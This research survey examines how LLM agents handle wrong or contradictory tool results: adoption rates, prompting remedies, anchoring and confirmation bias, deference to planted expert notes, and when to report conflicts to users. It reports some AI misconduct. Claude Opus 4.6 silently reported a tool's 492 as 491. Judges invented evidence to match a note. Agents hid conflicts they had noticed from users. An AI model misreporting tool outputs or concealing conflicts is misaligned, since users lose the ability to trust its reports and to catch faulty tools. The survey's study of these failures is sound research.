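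Even with more information, it was hard to know when to distrust the network. Wang and Vemuri tried a simple rule that switched to the lookup when most of the available evidence from linked papers agreed. The rule raised accuracy from 71% to 83% in the last row but lowered it from 29% to 18% in the first, with no overall gain. They estimated that any rule using four standard signals, including the network's own confidence, could achieve at most a third of the gain from always choosing the better alternative.

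Deferring to a tool is hardest to defend when the agent can examine the evidence itself. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave a vision model photographs containing a known object, along with a line of text in place of an object detector's report. When the text reported the object, the model gave a 99.3% probability that the object was visible. When the text reported that the object had not been found, the probability fell to 14.2%, even though the photographs were the same.

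A swing of that size is roughly what Bayes' rule would give if the detector were right about 97% of the time. The agent's real tools were much less accurate. In a sample of 802 tool outputs that another model could check against the image, at least 309 were wrong. That model's judgements were unreliable, since two runs disagreed on about a third of the sample, but even a generous correction leaves the tools' accuracy far below 97%. Wrong outputs did less damage in ordinary use than in the staged test. Of the 309 cases where the agent had the right answer before it received a wrong output, it abandoned that answer in 43.

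### Prompts that ask the agent to check

Changing the prompt is the cheapest remedy. Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the agents' prompts and tested six models:

- **COMPARE** asks the agent to compare the result with what it already knows and with the constraints of the task, and to base its answer on that comparison.
- **VERIFY** asks for one further check if the result conflicts with what the agent knows. The check has to use a different query or method, so repeating the call doesn't count.
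- **DISCLOSE** asks the agent to set out the competing claims in its answer and say which one it used and why.

The table shows the change from the original prompt in percentage points. Lower adoption and higher accuracy are better.

| Instruction | Search: adoption of wrong results | Search: accuracy with correct results | Sub-agent: adoption | Sub-agent: accuracy | Code: adoption | Code: accuracy |
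|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPARE | −5.3 | −3.3 | −9.8 | −4.5 | −9.0 | +0.2 |
| VERIFY | −4.0 | −0.1 | −4.0 | +1.8 | −9.8 | +0.1 |
| DISCLOSE | −2.9 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −1.8 | −1.6 | +0.1 |

COMPARE reduced adoption most for search and summaries, but it also lowered accuracy when the results were correct. VERIFY reduced adoption less there and caused no measurable loss of accuracy. None of these effects is large. Even with the best of the three instructions, agents still adopted about two thirds of the wrong search results.

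VERIFY may work better in practice than it did here. The researchers had also altered the follow-up searches, and a second request to the sub-agent returned the same false summary, so checking either way gave the agent no better evidence. VERIFY helped most with code, where the agent could do the calculation another way. The effect also varied a lot between models. With code, VERIFY lowered GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate by 29 points and left Gemma 4 31B's unchanged.

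The average for COMPARE hides a serious failure in one model. With correct search results, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. In the runs with altered results, it received the planted answer in only 49% of cases, down from 90%. It had probably stopped searching about half the time and was answering from memory. Its accuracy without a tool is 42.3%, so skipping half its searches would lower its accuracy to about 67%, close to the observed 71.5%. Soni's *ToolFailBench* separates skipping a tool from ignoring its result for this reason. A skipped search can't mislead the agent, so an adoption rate that leaves those runs out will not show the problem.

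### Prompts that tell the agent whom to trust

The models in *MemToC* couldn't make another call, so Varlamov and colleagues tested instructions about how to choose between the two answers. One warned that tool outputs "may be wrong or stale". Another asked the model to trust its own knowledge if it was confident, and to follow the tool otherwise. The last asked it to state any conflict and to answer "UNKNOWN" if it couldn't tell which side was right. These are the averages for the four small models, under one wording of the surrounding prompt:

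| Instruction | Kept a correct answer | Followed a correct tool | Repeated the tool when both were wrong | Declined after a tool error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 85% | 76% | 88% |
| Tool outputs may be wrong | 22% | 78% | 66% | 35% |
| Trust confident knowledge | 33% | 81% | 68% | 48% |
| State the conflict or answer "UNKNOWN" | 20% | 36% | 26% | 85% |

The instruction to trust confident knowledge did best on the main trade-off, but whether it helps overall depends on how often the tool is wrong. For Llama 8B, it raised retention by 41.3 points and reduced how often the model followed correct tool results by 8.4 points. The model knew about 30% of the answers. If the tool is wrong in a share p of cases, the gain is 0.30 × p × 41.3 points and the loss is 0.70 × (1 − p) × 8.4 points. The two are equal when p is about 32%, so with a more reliable tool the instruction would do this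 model more harm than good. A model that knew 80% of the answers and responded the same way would break even at about 5%, so the instruction is better suited to models that know more and tools that are wrong more often.

Telling the models to state the conflict or answer "UNKNOWN" made them much less likely to repeat a wrong value, but also less than half as likely to use a correct one. That would be a bad tradeoff in a system that has to answer immediately. The loss would be smaller in an agent that can look elsewhere, because an "UNKNOWN" could trigger another check.

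The last column shows the warning's least obvious drawback. The models declined to answer after 88% of tool errors without any added instruction, but after only 35% with the warning. A failed tool returns nothing to weigh against the model's memory, so a model that has just been told to consult its own knowledge tends to answer from it. Llama 8B does this even though it knows the answers to fewer than a third of the questions. The effect varied by model. With the warning, Gemma still declined 89.7% of the time, while Qwen's rate fell from 88.8% to 11.4%.

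Declining after every error isn't ideal either. When the researchers showed Llama 8B a "permission denied" message instead of "service unavailable", it answered from memory more often. The share of correct answers rose from 9% to 35% on questions it knew, but the share it declined fell from 90% to 54% on questions it didn't know. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

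Varlamov and colleagues counted an instruction as successful only if it raised retention without detectably reducing the use of correct results. That is a sensible minimum, but it would miss the change after tool errors.

### Labels, and keeping results out

A tool's provider can attach a label to each result. Yang and colleagues labelled altered search results with a source or a reliability rating and asked the agents to take the label into account. Marking a result as "low" reliability reduced adoption by 4.0 points, and marking it as "high" made no clear difference. Source labels had little effect. Adoption fell by 3.0 points when the label named X as the source and by 1.8 points when it named Reuters. When the agents weren't asked to consider the labels, none of the labels had a clear effect.

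Only altered results received labels, so nobody knows how much harm a "low" label does on a correct one. The provider also needs some basis for the rating. If it can tell which results are unreliable, removing them would help far more than labeling them, which still leaves about 70% of them in the agent's answers.

In their photograph experiment, Liu and colleagues added a prompt telling the model to distrust tool reports that contradicted the image. The probability it gave to the visible object rose from 14.2% to 46.1%, so the model was still wrong more often than not, even with a direct instruction for this exact situation. The prompt did almost no harm when the report was true, but in those cases the report and the image agreed. The experiment therefore doesn't test the main risk, which is that a sceptical agent rejects a detector that has found something the agent missed.

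Their main proposal is to keep doubtful results out of the context. They trained a small classifier, separate from the agent, to judge from the run so far whether each proposed call was worth making. In the original runs, 11.8% of calls changed the agent's preferred answer from wrong to right and 9.9% changed it from right to wrong, while the rest made no immediate difference. The classifier cut calls from 2.73 to 1.02 per question and cost by about a third, with accuracy roughly unchanged. But it runs before the result exists, so it can't detect a wrong one, and it would be risky for questions where the agent needs fresh information.

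For most agents, VERIFY is the instruction to try first. It was the only one tested that lowered adoption with all three tools and did no measurable harm when results were correct. VERIFY needs a second source that doesn't share the first one's faults. If there isn't one, the instruction to trust confident knowledge is worth testing, but only if the model knows the subject well and the tool is often wrong.

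With either instruction, the main danger is that the agent may adopt fewer wrong results only because it uses its tools less. A developer can check for this by running the same questions before and after adding the instruction, with a correct result, a wrong result and an error message, and counting the tool calls. If the agent adopts fewer wrong results but also makes fewer calls, follows fewer correct results or starts answering after errors, it has become less willing to rely on its tools without getting better at judging their results.

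## Revising a conclusion the agent has already reached

By the time an agent gets a contradictory tool result, it has usually committed in writing to a search query, a plan or a likely cause, and that text stays in its context while it reads the new result.

An agent is often right to keep an earlier conclusion, because some evidence led to it, but it is wrong to count the conclusion itself as extra evidence. Suppose the first results in the slow-website case make an overloaded database four times as likely as the alternatives combined, or 80% probable. The agent then sees a normal load reading, which is six times as likely if the database is not overloaded. The odds fall to 4 to 6, or 40%, so the agent should no longer treat the database as the main suspect. If it also counts its own sentence "the database is the bottleneck" as another 4-to-1 result, it gets odds of 16 to 6 and still puts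 the probability of an overloaded database at 73%.

An earlier step can also determine which evidence the agent sees. An agent that suspects the database will probably search the database logs, which contain little about the page code.

### Four reasons for staying on course

| Name | What keeps the agent on course | In the slow-website case |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An earlier answer, query or plan has more influence than its evidence warrants | Having blamed the database, the agent dismisses the normal load reading as a misleading average |
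| Confirmation bias | The agent looks for evidence that fits its hypothesis, or accepts such evidence more readily | It searches the logs for "database timeout" and never looks at the page code |
| Sunk cost | Work already done on one path makes the agent less willing to leave it | After ten steps spent tuning database queries, it tunes another |
| Yielding to the user | The user's opinion outweighs the evidence | The user suspects the database, so the agent blames it |

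All four causes can produce the same trajectory, so a tester has to vary one at a time to tell them apart. Researchers also use the names differently. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, coined "inertia bias" for an agent's attachment to its own earlier query, plan or conclusion, which this report includes under anchoring. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, use "anchoring" for the effect of the first search result.

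### The same results, from the agent's own search or from outside

To measure inertia bias, Zhang and colleagues built a test called IBIS. They had the model Qwen3-Max write factual questions and a search query for each, then ran the queries on Google. Three people judged from the titles and snippets what an agent should do next, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed. In 245 of these cases the results were clearly irrelevant, so the agent should search again, and in 209 at least one page looked worth opening.

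Each model saw every case in two versions with the same instructions. In one, the conversation showed the model calling the search tool and receiving the results. In the other, the same results appeared as outside reference material, with no sign that the model had searched for them.

| Model | Useless results, own search: searched again | Useless results, from outside: searched again | Useful results, own search: opened a page | Useful results, from outside: opened a page |
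|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.1% | 87.4% | 97.6% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.8% | 81.6% | 95.2% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 62.4% | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.4% | 59.2% | 97.6% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 25.3% | 100% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 26.1% | 41.2% | 97.6% | 96.7% |

Every model was worse at rejecting useless results when they seemed to come from its own search than when they seemed to come from outside. The paper puts the gap at roughly 15 to 30 points, though the individual figures run from 14 to 39. When a model handled a case correctly in only one of the two versions, it was the outside version 91.9% of the time. Surface features of the results, such as their number or the length of the snippets, did not predict which cases a model would handle differently between versions.

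The last two columns show a smaller effect in the other direction. After their own search, models were more willing to open a page, whether or not one was worth opening. If both mistakes are equally bad, GPT-4.1 gains from the outside version only when more than about 24% of its searches return nothing useful. In a manual review of a GPT-4.1 agent on GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, irrelevant results misled the agent in 24.0% of its searches. The share of useless searches was probably somewhat higher, because the agent must have rejected some irrelevant results. If the share were 30%, the net gain would be about three points, far smaller than the 39-point gap.

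IBIS also changes more than ownership. One version contains a tool call followed by its result, after which opening a page is probably the usual next step in agents' training examples. Qwen3-Max wrote the queries, so the other five models were judging a query that the conversation only attributed to them. The test shows that how an earlier step is presented can change a model's judgement, but not that authorship is the reason.

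### Whether authorship matters

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether having written a draft affects how a model judges a correction to it. They used prompts with rules that a program could check, such as writing everything in capitals. When a model's draft broke a rule, the researchers found a small edit that fixed the fault without breaking any other rule. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a model from another family judged the same draft and edit in a new conversation.

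Across 85 drafts from four mid-tier models, the models that wrote the drafts rejected the good edit 15.3% of the time, and fresh models rejected it 20.4% of the time. If the writers had been defending their own work, they should have rejected it more often than the fresh models did. The difference could be due to chance, and the fresh models are an inconsistent baseline, since their rejection rate ranged from 8.8% to 43.6% depending on whose drafts they judged. Guey and Bougault caution that they could have missed an effect smaller than about 13 percentage points. In 38 of 39 rejections by the model that wrote the draft, it pointed to a flaw in the edit, such as an added name that spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme.

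Xiao and Yu found no effect of authorship either. They gave search agents a summary of unsuccessful earlier steps and described it either as the agent's own work or as a previous assistant's notes. They detected no difference in how often any of the ten models changed strategy, and for eight of the models they could rule out a difference of more than five points.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that Qwen-72B accepted a false claim about a mathematics problem 83.3% of the time when the claim appeared in the model's own reasoning. When the same kind of claim was labelled as text from the user, a tool or a memory store, the rate was 3.3%, the same as with no planted claim. The paper attributes this to instruction training, which gives models a lot of practice in responding to users and tools but little in checking their own reasoning.

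These findings are compatible if the position of the text in the conversation matters more than its stated author. Xiao and Yu changed only how a block of text was described and found no clear effect. The two tests with large effects moved the text out of the model's own turns. In Guey and Bougault's test, the models that wrote drafts also had them in their own turns, but a later message showed them a specific correction and asked for a decision, which is a familiar kind of request. This explanation is an inference from four different set-ups and still needs a direct test.

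The models Yang and colleagues tested accepted wrong numbers far more often from a real tool call than from a user, so the 3.3% figure should not reassure anyone about real tools.

### Not found, not opened, or opened and discounted

An agent that keeps a wrong answer may never have found the opposing evidence, may have found it without opening it, or may have read it and kept the answer anyway. Xiao and Yu built 1,000 small fictional worlds to tell these cases apart. Each has a question and 19 to 29 short documents, which the agent can search by keyword and open one at a time within a fixed number of calls. A program generated the documents, so the researchers knew which answer each one supported.

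In the test of confirmation bias, three documents supported the right answer and three supported a wrong one. The user either asked only the question or also said they believed the wrong answer but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. The table lists the six models whose accuracy clearly fell, with the drops in percentage points in the middle columns.

| Model | Accuracy | Found opposing evidence | Opened opposing evidence | Gave the user's wrong answer after opening it |
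|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% |

The two GPT models missed the evidence when they searched. Luna put the user's candidate in 79% of its queries, up from 14%, so the keyword search returned documents that mentioned that person. The share of its searches that returned mostly documents supporting the wrong answer rose from 40% to 84%. A search engine that does more than match words may reduce this effect.

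Qwen3-Next usually found the opposing documents but didn't open them. MiniMax, GLM and Haiku opened them nearly as often as before but gave the wrong answer more often. MiniMax gave the wrong answer in 23% of such runs even when the user had suggested nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss.

The hypothesis in this test came from the user, so the results may reflect trust in the user as much as confirmation bias. When the agents had to state their own hypothesis before searching, only GLM-5's accuracy changed clearly, and it improved. But the people and events were invented, so the agents had no reason to believe their first guess, unlike an agent that reaches a conclusion after ten steps of work.

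Telling agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis helped when it addressed the stage at which they failed. It raised accuracy by 30 points for Luna, 40 for Sol and 23 for Qwen. GLM also gained 30 points, although it opened opposing documents about as often as before, so the instruction must have changed how it used them. MiniMax opened more opposing documents, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. Telling agents to open a source for each candidate answer they had seen barely changed Qwen's accuracy and lowered MiniMax's by 12.5 points. The researchers tried these instructions on only six models, as an exploratory check.

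### Dead ends and first results

In the sunk-cost test, Xiao and Yu started the agent with a record of ten searches along a path that could not lead to the answer. They also tested it with an equally long record of unrelated searches, because a long context can affect an agent by itself. Qwen3-Next switched to the productive path in 100% of runs with no record, 87% with the unrelated record and 23.5% with the dead-end record. Length therefore accounts for 13 points of the drop and the dead end for another 63.5.

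Qwen was an outlier. In seven other models, the dead end lowered the switching rate by 3.6 to 17.4 points, and MiniMax always switched. "Sunk cost" may also be the wrong name for this persistence. In people, the effect is tied to having made the failed investment themselves, but these agents persisted just as much when the work was described as someone else's. They may have persisted because the record of the dead end gave them names to use in the next query.

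The order of search results affected more models. The first page always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting the wrong answer and one irrelevant document, and the researchers swapped the positions of the first two. In nine of the ten models, putting the document for the wrong answer first raised the share of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. The tenth, Claude Fable 5, returned too many empty responses for a clear result. When the models received all the evidence in full without searching, order had a detectable effect only on Qwen.

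Reading further was enough to keep some models from giving the wrong answer. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 runs where it opened the right document and in 43% of the 142 runs where it didn't. MiniMax, however, gave the wrong answer in 66% of runs even after opening the right document. Each agent had only three calls, so allowing more might have reduced the effect.

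### Overruling good evidence

An agent can also abandon a conclusion that it should keep. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied agents that judge whether another agent completed its task. These judges can read the whole trajectory, run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judge first assessed a run three times without a hint, and the researchers took the majority answer as its verdict. They then repeated the process with an added sentence stating that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict.

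This one sentence made all four judges overturn some correct verdicts on all five datasets, as many as 40%. In one example, a judge confirmed that a database migration had moved all 200 rows and scored the run 0.99. When the false note was added, the judge confirmed the rows again but deferred to the expert and failed the run. Even a hedged remark from someone who claimed only to have skimmed the run overturned about a tenth of correct verdicts.

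A panel of models compared the judges' behaviour with and without the note and sorted the harmful changes into three kinds:

- **Over-trust:** the judge investigates, reaches the right conclusion and then reverses it to agree with the note.
- **Hallucination:** the judge invents evidence or a requirement that supports the note.
- **Under-investigation:** the judge stops at the first sign that the note is right.

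Over-trust accounted for 67% of the harmful changes for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.7, while the two open-weight judges' errors were spread across all three kinds. The Claude judges also changed their verdicts more often when they investigated longer. This doesn't show that investigating does harm, because the correlation is weak, at about 0.2, and difficult cases may both take longer and be easier to overturn.

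This behavior is closer to yielding to the user than to confirmation bias, as the paper calls it, because the opinion came from outside and the judge gave up a conclusion it had just reached itself. Some deference to an expert is reasonable when the evidence is unclear, but a judge that has counted all 200 rows has little reason to defer. A note that asserted a fault influenced Sonnet far more than one that asked it to check for the fault, so anyone who passes an earlier opinion to an agent should phrase it as a question.

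The best remedy was a line warning the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable. With the warning, the judge abandoned 5% of its correct verdicts instead of 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of its wrong verdicts instead of 30%. The warning therefore improves accuracy overall if the judge's first verdict is right in more than about 58% of the cases where a note contradicts it. Brown and colleagues wrote the line knowing what kind of note the judge would face, so it may work less well against other kinds.

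### A memorised answer against correct reasoning

Sometimes the earlier conclusion comes from the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes "answer thrashing", in which the model switches back and forth between two answers. On one geometry problem during training, the model repeatedly calculated a triangle's area as 24 cm² but kept writing 48. It identified the error each time but still gave 48 as its final answer.

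The correct answer was 24, but the answer key was wrong, so training had rewarded the model for answering 48. Anthropic traced the 48 to an internal feature that was already active while the model read the problem. The model had apparently memorised the answer, and its calculation did not override it. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with faulty answer keys but not in ordinary pilot use, and expects it to be rare outside training. The case shows that an agent can detect a contradiction, state the right answer and still fail to act on it.

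The same document reports that, in automated tests, Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported tool results that were wrong or surprising. In one case, a tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer is 491, and the model reported the tool's result as 491. It had computed 491 internally while reading the question, before it called the tool, and that earlier result overrode the tool's output.

Internal features linked to deception activated only after the model wrote 491. Anthropic therefore concludes that the model registered the falsehood after writing it and had not set out to deceive. The user gets the right answer but a false account of the tool, and has no reason to suspect that the tool is broken.

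### Why drop an answer but keep a search?

It seems odd that the small models in *MemToC* gave up most of their correct remembered answers when a tool contradicted them, while the models in IBIS often stuck with a search query that had plainly failed.

One hypothesis is that the remembered answer is missing from the context. Testers usually get the model's closed-book answer in a separate conversation, so when the tool result arrives, the model has no written answer to stick to. A query or an interim conclusion is already in the context.

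Two experiments suggest that models are more likely to keep an answer when they can see it. In Jeripity Venkata's test, GPT-5.5 followed false sentences about well-known facts less often when its own answer appeared in an earlier turn. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), models answered a question, received advice and answered again. They changed their answers 17.2% of the time when they could see their first answer and 33.2% when they could not.

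Other evidence fits the hypothesis less well. Even with its own answer in view, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed nearly all of Jeripity Venkata's false sentences. The study of advice is also evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which text in the context outweighs what the model learned in training. Models changed their initial answer 74.5% of the time in a condition labelled "Answer Wrong", compared with 8.8% when their answer appeared as usual, so they were not merely copying what they saw. Opus 4.6 also preferred its own 491 to the tool's 492, although it had not written 491 down first.

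The two results may also conflict less than they seem to. A model that stays with its query in IBIS opens a page that its search tool returned, so it is still relying too much on a tool, as the models in *MemToC* did. A general habit of using whatever a tool has just returned would explain both results.

A tester could compare the two explanations by having an agent write an interim answer, then giving it a contradictory tool result. The tester would leave the answer in the context for half the runs and remove it for the rest. If the presence of the written answer explains the difference, agents should follow the tool less often when they can see that answer. If habit explains it, removing the answer should change little.

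### Judging evidence without the history

If an agent's earlier steps distort its judgement, a developer can hide them while it judges. Zhang and colleagues built this into NIS-Agent, a research system in which a managing agent hands searches to a search agent. The system works as follows:

1. The search agent writes a query and receives titles and snippets.
2. A separate model call sees only the task, the query and the results, and decides which pages are relevant. If none is, the system rewrites the query and searches again.
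3. When the managing agent thinks it has an answer, another call rebuilds its argument as a chain of numbered steps, each linked to the observations or earlier steps behind it.
4. A further call checks each step alone, looking only at whether the inference follows from its premises. The managing agent then reads the comments with its full history in view and can overrule them.

On IBIS, the separate relevance check in step 2 raised GPT-4.1's rate of rejecting useless results from 20.4% to 86.9%, and the model still opened a page in 96.2% of cases where one looked useful. All six models rejected useless results more often than they had after their own search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved only from 66.1% to 75.5%, a smaller gain than when the results came from outside.

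A comparison on 50 GAIA questions suggests that hiding the search agent's history from the filter reduces searches more than adding the filter does. The agent averaged 9.8 searches with no filter, 8.9 with a filter that could see its history, and 7.6 with a filter that could not.

The effect on final answers was smaller. With GPT-4o, the complete system answered 61.8% of GAIA's 165 questions correctly, compared with 54.9% for the system it was based on. Accuracy fell to 59.4% without the filter, 58.8% without step 4 and 57.0% without steps 3 and 4. These drops amount to four, five and eight questions, with one attempt per question, so chance could explain part of them.

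Isolation also saved money because each judgement needed less text. NIS-Agent used about 147,000 tokens per question, compared with 220,000 for the original system, although its output grew from 2,200 to 3,200 tokens. For NIS-8B, a small model trained in the same study, the two rates of rejecting useless results differed by less than two percentage points.

The step-by-step check also worked on mathematics. GPT-4.1 scored 68.7% on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, with the check and 35.3% with an ordinary review of the reasoning. But the check also broke the argument into steps, so isolation may not explain the whole difference.

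The filter most often failed by discarding a page whose snippet looked irrelevant. For example, one question needed a figure from deep inside a company's annual report, but the snippet showed only the report's title and date. The agent could often recover by finding the same evidence elsewhere.

Hiding earlier opinions may also help when several agents share a record. *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulated a child's visits to several medical specialists, all played by GPT-4o. Early notes in the shared medical record strongly influenced later specialists, even when new evidence contradicted those notes, and hiding the notes reduced the effect. The agents changed their beliefs most reliably when someone pointed out a contradiction and they had to address it. The simulation covered a single invented case, so it doesn't show how often hiding earlier opinions helps.

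### When the error is still in the world

Isolation suits questions that the evidence alone can settle, such as whether a page is relevant. It is riskier once the agent has acted, because removing a mistaken action from the agent's history does not reverse its effects.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this on planning tasks in which an agent fills a grid, for example with the meals and venues for a week. They stopped 319 runs after the agent had saved a wrong value, then edited the history in different ways. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 took over with the wrong value still saved. The score was the share of the next few unfinished entries that the new agent got right.

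| What the history contained | Entries right |
|---|---|
| The original error | 50.1% |
| The error and a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| The error and a truthful note giving the correct value | 65.8% |
| A false record that the agent had saved the correct value | 43.7% |

The last two versions both contained the correct value, but the new agent did worse with the false record than with no edit. It may have treated the entry as finished and never gone back to it. That would explain only part of the loss, because more of it came from other entries, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

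The truthful note had other advantages. It came in a user message, while the false record was in the agent's own turn, so the role effect in *The Self-Correction Illusion* may have contributed. The note also gave the correct value, which a system that cleans up an agent's history would rarely know. In a follow-up, a warning that identified the wrong step without correcting it had no clear effect.

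In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues stopped agents just after the agents changed a database in a simulated set of everyday apps. They varied whether the change had taken effect and whether the app's confirmation message reported success or failure. The figures are the share of whole tasks completed.

| What happened to the change | Message reported success | Message reported failure |
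|---|---|---|
| It took effect | 48.8% | 38.5% |
| It did not take effect | 28.5% | 45.4% |

Agents did better when the message was true, even if it reported a failure. After a false report of failure, Claude Sonnet 5 often repeated the change. In tasks where the step had added a record, it added the record again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% after a true report of success. The failure message explicitly stated that no data had changed, which may have strengthened the effect. Adding six more models brought the total to eight, and for seven of the eight, the value of a success message clearly depended on whether the change had taken effect.

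A developer can allow for both problems by choosing what to hide from each call. In the slow-website case, a separate call could weigh the load figures and the timeouts without seeing that the agent had already blamed the database. The agent repairing the site still needs to know that it has moved the database to a larger server, even if that move was a mistake.

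## Deciding whether to report the disagreement, ask, or stop

After weighing a contradiction, an agent must decide what to tell the user. It can resolve the contradiction without mentioning it, resolve it and report it, ask the user before continuing, or stop and explain why. A user who learns of the conflict from the final report can correct the agent's choice only after it has acted. Asking or stopping lets the user step in before then.

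### What silence saves and what it hides

Many conflicts are too minor to mention. For example, one page may give a kettle's weight as 1.2 kg and another as 1.19 kg, or two logs may record the same event a fifth of a second apart. Reading about every such difference leaves users with less attention for the ones that matter, and people who get many false alarms tend to stop reading them. Agents could easily raise too many. At the rates Kraishan measured, if 5% of tool results were wrong, only about one in ten of the agents' objections would be justified.

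On the other hand, the user may know something the agent can't find out. In the slow-website case, the user might know that the metrics tool reads the backup machine, and could settle the question in seconds. Errors also spread when someone copies the answer into a document or a second agent receives it as a one-line summary, because neither has reason to check it. And a user who discovers one hidden conflict can't tell which earlier answers left out another.

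An agent can do harm by not reporting a disagreement with its tool, even when the agent is right. For example, when a tool returned 492, Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the difference, which hid the tool's fault.

### A rule for when to report

The arguments for silence are strongest when an error would cost little, and the arguments for disclosure are strongest when it would cost a lot. That suggests a simple rule. The agent should report a conflict when

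p × C > k

where p is the chance that the agent has settled the conflict wrongly, C is the cost of an error that the user doesn't know about, and k is the cost of interrupting. If a report would prevent only part of the damage, C should include only that part.

How much an agent disrupts the user's work depends on how it raises the disagreement. A sentence in the final report takes about 15 seconds to read, while a question might take the user five minutes to answer, and the work may have to wait until then.

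Suppose the agent in the slow-website case concludes that the site opens too few database connections. It can raise the limit and lower it again later, but it thinks there is a 20% chance that its diagnosis is wrong. If the diagnosis is wrong and the agent has said nothing, someone will spend 30 minutes finding out what changed. If the agent has explained the change and the conflicting evidence, someone can undo the change in five minutes.

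Suppose the agent has copied the database to a new server and the next step is to delete the old copy. The copying tool reports that it moved every record, but a row count on the new server is 300 orders short. The agent thinks the count is out of date and estimates a 2% chance that orders are missing. If they are missing and the agent deletes the old copy, reconstructing them will take 40 hours of work, and reporting the disagreement afterwards won't avoid that.

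| | Raise the connection limit | Delete the old database |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent is wrong | 20% | 2% |
| Cost of an error the user doesn't know about | 30 minutes | 2,400 minutes |
| Cost of an error the user knows about | 5 minutes | 2,400 minutes |
| Expected cost of acting and saying nothing | 6 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Expected cost of acting and saying so | 1.25 minutes | 48.25 minutes |
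| Expected cost of asking first | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

The agent should raise the limit and report that it did, but it should ask before deleting the database, even though it is ten times less likely to be wrong about the deletion. It could skip asking only if the chance that orders are missing were below about 0.2% (5/2,400). The agent should first try a fresh row count, which would take less effort than asking. If the conflict remains and the user doesn't answer, the agent should stop and keep the old copy, which only takes up some storage.

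The same arithmetic justifies not reporting trivial conflicts. If there is a 1% chance that the agent has picked the wrong weight for the kettle, and the error would waste five minutes, the expected loss is three seconds, which is less time than it would take to read about the conflict.

The rule fails when the agent misjudges p. Suppose it puts the chance of missing orders at 0.1%, but it is wrong in 5% of cases like this one. It calculates an expected loss of 2.4 minutes from deleting the old copy without asking, so it goes ahead. The true expected loss is two hours. An agent that overestimates p asks too often.

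Overconfidence is especially likely here because p comes from the same reasoning that settled the conflict. An agent that has just explained away a low load reading as a misleading average will also think it is probably right about the database. If the agent never noticed the conflict, it has no estimate of p. Sampling the model several times doesn't solve this, since Bahuguna found that the answers two small models agreed on most were often wrong.

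A developer can reduce the problem by estimating p from the agent's record on similar conflicts rather than from its stated confidence. For deletions, payments and messages to outsiders, it is safer to require confirmation for any unresolved conflict, however sure the agent is.

### How often agents speak up

Measured rates of disclosure are low, although each study counted something different:

| Study | What the researchers counted | Told the user about the conflict |
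|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Answers that adopted an altered search or code result | 4.2% |
| Varlamov and colleagues | 120 answers that followed a wrong tool result | 0% |
| *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* | 1,383 runs in which a stored user preference contradicted a stored procedure | 11.0% |
| Lee and colleagues | Answers to a prompt with two incompatible instructions | 22% |

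The first two rows understate how often agents report a disagreement overall, because they leave out agents that rejected the wrong result and said so. But they cover the cases where a warning would have helped most, because the user was getting a wrong answer.

Much of the 4.2% comes from one model, Muse Glimmer 30B, which warned the user in about half of the search runs in which it adopted the planted answer. Without Muse, the rate falls to 1.5%. A model can evidently give such warnings without a special prompt. But Muse still adopted 67.7% of the planted search errors, so warning users more often did not make it much better at rejecting wrong results.

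Many of the agents that didn't warn the user had noticed a problem. Yang and colleagues read summaries of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's reasoning in search runs where it adopted the planted answer. Of these summaries, 62.8% mentioned a conflict, but none of the corresponding answers warned the user. In the arithmetic runs where two Qwen models gave the altered number, they had first written the correct value in their reasoning 73% and 64% of the time. When GPT-5.4-mini adopted the planted answer in search runs, only 14.6% of its summaries mentioned a conflict, though a summary may omit doubts that appear in the full reasoning.

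In *MemToC*, two annotators read 120 answers from five small models and found no mention of the disagreement, which puts the true rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. This result is harder to interpret. The prompt required each answer to end with a line in a fixed format. The models could comment on the disagreement before that line, but they weren't instructed to. They also weren't shown their closed-book answers, so some may not have detected a conflict. On an earlier version of the benchmark, with different questions and labelling rules, 11 of 118 answers acknowledged the conflict.

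The main evidence that people want to hear about these conflicts is that the study's two annotators preferred answers that mentioned them. When both sources were wrong, they also preferred a statement of uncertainty to an unexplained refusal. However, both annotators were also authors of the study. They judged one scenario at a time, and a user who has already read 30 such notes that day might not share their preference.

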